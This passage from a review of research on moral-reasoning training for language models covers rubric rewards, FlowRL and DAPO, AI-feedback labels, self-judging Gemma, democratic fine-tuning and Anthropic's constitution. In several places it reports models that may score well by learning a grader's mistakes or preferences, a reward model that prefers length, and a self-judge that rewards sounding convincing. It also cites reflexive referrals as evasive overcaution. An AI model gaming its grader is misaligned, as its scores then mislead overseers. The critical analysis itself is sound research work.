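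where $j_i$ is 1 if the judge finds criterion $i$ in the response and 0 if not. Dividing the two parts separately makes faults far more costly. Suppose a rubric has positive weights adding up to 46 and negative weights adding up to 5. If a response commits every listed fault, it loses about a tenth of the scale when all the weights go into one sum, but half of the scale under this formula. That partly corrects the usual imbalance in rubrics, which reward content much more than they punish errors. It also means that these scores aren't comparable with the ones that Chiu and colleagues published.

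Using GPT-5 to grade every answer during training would have been too expensive, so the team had it grade a varied set of sample answers and trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to imitate its grades. This small judge matched GPT-5 87% of the time on the general dilemmas and 69% of the time on a separate set of 150 cases that require reasoning within an assigned moral theory.

The team tested whether moral questions need a special kind of training. Most reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whichever answer scores highest. FlowRL instead trains the model to write each answer with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and a larger $\beta$ favours high scores more strongly. If replies like A and B earned equal rewards, the model should write them equally often. Since moral dilemmas often have several defensible answers, the team expected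 FlowRL to do better.

| Training method | Qwen, general | Qwen, theory | Llama, general | Llama, theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| PPO | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| GRPO | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| REINFORCE++ | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| DAPO | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| FlowRL | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.72 |

The models are Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, raised Qwen's score on the general dilemmas from 0.37 to 0.67 and gave the best results in every column.

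The paper doesn't say whether GPT-5 or the small judge produced the final scores, or whether the models were tested on dilemmas they had trained on, so it's unclear how much the gains mean. If the small judge produced the scores, the models may have gained partly by learning its mistakes. If the models had trained on the test dilemmas, they may have learned what each rubric required. The theory cases give a reason for suspicion, because Qwen gained 0.31 there with DAPO, as much as on the general dilemmas, although the small judge had disagreed with GPT-5 nearly a third of the time.

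Zhang, Liu and colleagues conclude that moral reasoning doesn't inherently need methods that seek diversity. The table supports the narrower conclusion that one reward-maximising method did better than FlowRL, the only diversity-seeking method they tried. FlowRL still beat PPO and GRPO in every column and came second in three of the four. The scores also couldn't show the benefit FlowRL is meant to have, because they average the quality of single answers. A model that gives the same good answer eight times scores as well as one that gives eight different good answers.

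The team also mapped the meaning of high-scoring answers to six moral dilemmas and six mathematics problems. The moral answers clustered together, while the mathematical ones spread out. In one dilemma, a fashion blogger must decide whether to praise a poor dress in return for career opportunities. Six answers, two from each of three trained models, all listed the pros and cons of both options, then recommended an honest but constructive review and a private word with the brand.

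The paper treats this as a sign that good moral answers are naturally alike, but an equally good explanation is that the reward made them alike. A rubric gives credit for mentioning both sides and offering practical steps, and a compromise earns most of those points. A compromise is sensible for the blogger, but the same habit might lead the model to tell the daughter to "talk to him, involve his doctor and try some extra help at home" every time, even when her father has just set fire to the kitchen.

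### Labels and rewards from other models

An and Du had no labels from philosophers, so they asked Claude Sonnet 4 to apply three moral theories to 680 dilemmas, each with two options. Claude reasoned through each dilemma as a utilitarian (produce the most good), a deontologist (keep to one's duties and never do certain things) and a virtue ethicist (act as a person of good character would), and chose an option each time. In one dilemma, a soldier must decide whether to kill a wounded enemy who can't fight now but soon will. Claude chose to kill him when reasoning as a utilitarian, but not when applying the other two theories.

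They then trained a separate 4-billion-parameter model for each theory, using 119 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed. A model earned 3 points for choosing its theory's option, lost 1 for choosing the other and lost 3 for an unclear choice. It also earned 0.3 points for each of the theory's keywords it used, up to a maximum of 2. A wrong choice always scores lower than a right one, even with this bonus, but the bonus does reward a model for sounding like a follower of its theory, such as utilitarianism.

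On 50 other dilemmas, the utilitarian model's score rose from 0.207 to 0.964 and the deontological model's from 0.207 to 0.657. Training didn't help the virtue model. The researchers calculated these scores with a formula that magnifies the differences between how often a model's choices matched each of the three theories. With a scaling constant of 0.1, for example, a model that matched the utilitarian labels 70% of the time and each of the others 32% of the time would score 0.96. They also reported each model's best score on these same 50 dilemmas from any point in training, and the deontological model got worse after its peak.

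The study shows that a small model can carry a pattern of choices over to new dilemmas, but the pattern may not be utilitarianism. Many utilitarians would spare the wounded soldier, because armies that kill the wounded invite the same treatment, which leaves everyone worse off. A philosopher could have caught this quickly. Experts who disagree about which theory is right can still agree on what a theory implies, so checking a theory's implications is one of the easier ways to use them.

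In *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback*, a FLAIRS conference paper, Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues (2026) used AI feedback to train models in five branches of ethics. They first trained Flan-T5-XL, an older model, with SFT to give the verdicts in ETHICS, a large collection of moral scenarios labelled by people. They then trained it further with PPO. In one version, the reward came from a small reward model trained on Gemini 1.5 Pro's preferences between written justifications. In the other, a language model scored the justifications directly. The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the human labels.

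| Branch of ethics | Before training | After SFT | PPO with reward model | PPO with direct scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 52.0% | 62.7% | 52.3% | 51.3% |
| Virtue | 55.5% | 78.6% | 56.4% | 56.6% |
| Utilitarianism | 33.3% | 96.9% | 32.2% | 33.6% |
| Deontology | 51.2% | 48.5% | 51.9% | 51.4% |
| Justice | 57.9% | 61.5% | 59.5% | 57.0% |

SFT helped in four branches, though the utilitarian result is inflated because an option's position partly revealed the label. Reinforcement learning then reversed nearly all of these gains. Duarte-Vasquez and colleagues suggest that the reward models required better justifications than Flan-T5-XL could write, and gave low scores even to good ones.

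Two other causes seem at least as likely. First, SFT trained the model to give verdicts and the test scored verdicts, but the reward scored justifications, so nothing in the reward kept the model's verdicts correct. Second, some of the reward models had learned the wrong preference. The researchers tested them on pairs in which Gemini's justification was supposed to be better than one from the older Llama 2. For justice, the reward model preferred Llama 2's justification 93.75% of the time. The paper reports this as 93.75% accuracy on the grounds that Llama 2's justifications turned out to be more detailed, but a reward model that simply prefers longer answers isn't judging justice.

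This result shows why a developer should check what a reward model has learned before training on it. A philosopher reading 50 of those pairs would have noticed the problem. The result doesn't rule out AI feedback in ethics, because the models were weak and the setup had faults.

### Decisive but easily swayed

If ethicists can agree on which arguments are good, a developer might reward the quality of a model's arguments instead of its verdicts. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tried this without ethicists at Google DeepMind, using a version of Gemma 4 with 4.5 billion effective parameters.

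A larger model extracted dilemmas from four classic novels and wrote each as a pair of duties. A logic program checked that the character could fulfil either duty but not both, which ruled out easy compromises, and 156 dilemmas passed. For each dilemma, the model being trained wrote eight arguments from each of five ethical perspectives. It then judged its own arguments by comparing all 28 pairs in each set of eight, in both orders. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Arguments that won more often earned a higher reward.

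Before training, the judge agreed reasonably well with human raters. On pairs of arguments written by people, it picked the one the raters preferred 78.5% of the time, excluding the third of pairs on which it had no stable preference. It did best when the raters' preference was strong.

The researchers then tested moral judgment on material that had played no part in training.

| Measure | Before | After |
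|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is hedged or indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and more consistent, but its judgment did not improve. It sided with whoever told the story almost as often as before, accepted users' framing somewhat more, and understood fables slightly less well. It also used "must" and "should" much more and gave fewer reasons introduced by "because".

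De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts takes its premises from the easiest source, the user's message. If the daughter writes that her father "obviously can't cope any more", such a model may accept this when it should have questioned it, and build a firm, well-organised case for moving him. That would be worse advice than a hesitant reply, but a worried reader would find it more persuasive.

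A second experiment supports this explanation. The researchers gave the untrained model four carefully chosen examples of direct verdicts in its prompt. Reordering the options then changed its verdict only 2.1% of the time. The model also sided with the narrator less often, at 26.8%, but it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases.

The study covers only one small model, with a single run for each version, and no person graded the trained model's arguments. The model itself scored the framing measure, although a larger Gemma model confirmed the direction of the change. The results for order, siding with the narrator and fables needed no judge, so they are more trustworthy than most scores in this field. They are also a reason to be careful with reasoning labels, because "argues well" can mean that a reply weighs the right things or that it sounds convincing, and the model evidently rewarded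 sounding convincing to some extent when it judged itself.

### Values from the public, principles from a company

Two other approaches don't ask ethicists to judge answers. One gathers values from the public. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* describes a project that won a grant from OpenAI. The project starts with a chatbot that shows people a difficult message and asks what a model should consider when replying. It keeps asking until it can write a short "values card" that the person endorses. For the daughter's question, one card might read "protect him from harm" and another "help him choose while he still can".

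Participants then see other people's cards and say which are wise to consider, and whether one card includes everything that matters in another and improves on it. Their answers form a moral graph. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) describes each entry in the graph as a context and two cards, the second of which a participant considered wiser in that context. Participants overwhelmingly endorsed their cards and said the process had clarified their own values.

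To train a model, developers would build a reward model with three parts. The first finds the region of the graph that resembles the user's situation, the second picks the wisest values there, and the third scores how well a reply follows those values. Picking the wisest values is the hardest part. Under the project's proposal, if Alice thinks Betty's card is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's, Alice's vote could also count for Carla's card. A setting controls how far along such chains a vote counts. A low setting keeps the result close to what people said, while a high one favours the cards at the end of the chains, which few people may have voted for directly.

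This is an interesting way to recognise moral experts without credentials, because people point to those whose values they find wiser than their own. But people may also call a card wiser because the language model that wrote it phrased it better. The process also assumes that some solution balances everyone's values, and *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* warns against using the process where one side has to lose, as may be the case in the daughter's family. The post only proposes a way to train a model, so it offers no evidence about the advice that such a model would give.

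The other approach is for a company to write down its principles and explain them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It generally favors good judgment over strict rules, keeps a short list of absolute prohibitions for extreme cases such as help with biological weapons, and gives reasons for the rules it sets.

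Their main argument is about how training generalises. If developers teach a model always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional topic, even when that doesn't serve the person, the model may learn that it is the kind of system that cares more about "covering myself" than about the person asking. Training on answer C (the cautious referral) could therefore make the model evasive elsewhere. This is plausible, but the document offers no experiment to support it.

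The constitution is better suited to the daughter's question than the seven counselling principles behind PsyCoPref, which protected only the client. Under the constitution, Claude should respect a user's right to decide matters "within their own life and purview", but where the father lives is not simply within the daughter's purview. Claude should also give weight to the interests of people who are not giving it instructions, and use its judgment to decide how much.

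*Claude's new constitution* says that Anthropic uses the constitution at various stages of training, and that Claude uses it to produce synthetic training data. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) adds that it helps to rank responses. The training on relationship advice described earlier, in which one copy of Claude graded another's answers, shows how written principles can replace human comparisons.

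Outside experts played a smaller part. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that Anthropic consulted them in areas where AI poses higher risks, and ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude* lists law, psychology and philosophy among their fields. Anthropic thanks the external reviewers in the constitution but doesn't name them, so readers can't tell which passages reflect their advice.

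| Approach | Who supplies the moral judgment | What it asks of experts |
|---|---|---|
| MoReBench criteria | Philosophers | Write and review about 23 criteria for each dilemma |
| Moral graph | Members of the public | Nothing beyond what it asks of anyone else |
| Anthropic's constitution | Company staff, then the model that applies the text | Comment on the principles |

*Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* objects that constitutions are too short and vague, that nobody can inspect how models interpret their terms, and that the public has no part in them. It predates Anthropic's 2026 constitution, which is much longer and explains its terms. These changes help with the shortness and vagueness, and somewhat with the problem of interpretation, but they don't give the public a role, since Anthropic still decides what the constitution says. Outsiders can read the text and object to it, as with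 any published policy.

### Coverage, judgment or a better fit to the grader

A higher score after training could mean that a model mentions more of what matters, that its judgment is better, or that it has learned to match its grader's preferences. A gain from better coverage should remain under a different grader, and philosophers who haven't seen the rubric should notice the better coverage. A model with better judgment should change its advice when a relevant fact changes, but not when an irrelevant one does. A gain from matching the grader's preferences should shrink or disappear when someone else grades.

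The gains Zhang, Liu and colleagues report probably come partly from coverage and partly from fit. Most MoReBench criteria reward a response for including something, and Zhu and Lazar's results suggest that even small models can list most of the relevant considerations when asked. Training may therefore have taught Qwen to include considerations it could already list. That would be useful, because the daughter can't act on a consideration the model never mentions. But we can't tell how much of the gain is coverage without knowing who graded the final answers.

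MoralReason shows that a trained model better fits Claude's idea of three ethical theories. Two studies measured judgment independently of the reward. In the FLAIRS study, reinforcement learning undid most of the accuracy gained from supervised fine-tuning, and De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues found that consistency improved but judgment did not. No study has yet shown that training on ethicists' reasoning labels improves a model's judgment, but this hasn't been tested well.

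Ethicists could help build one without agreeing on a verdict. They could write two versions of the daughter's message that differ in a single fact, such as whether her father can explain what he would do if he fell and couldn't reach the phone. Supporters of A and B should both expect a good adviser to take that difference into account. They could write two more versions that differ only in who is asking, the daughter who wants to move him or the brother who doesn't. If the trained model gives the same advice in the first pair and switches sides in the second, it has not become a better adviser, even if its rubric score has risen.
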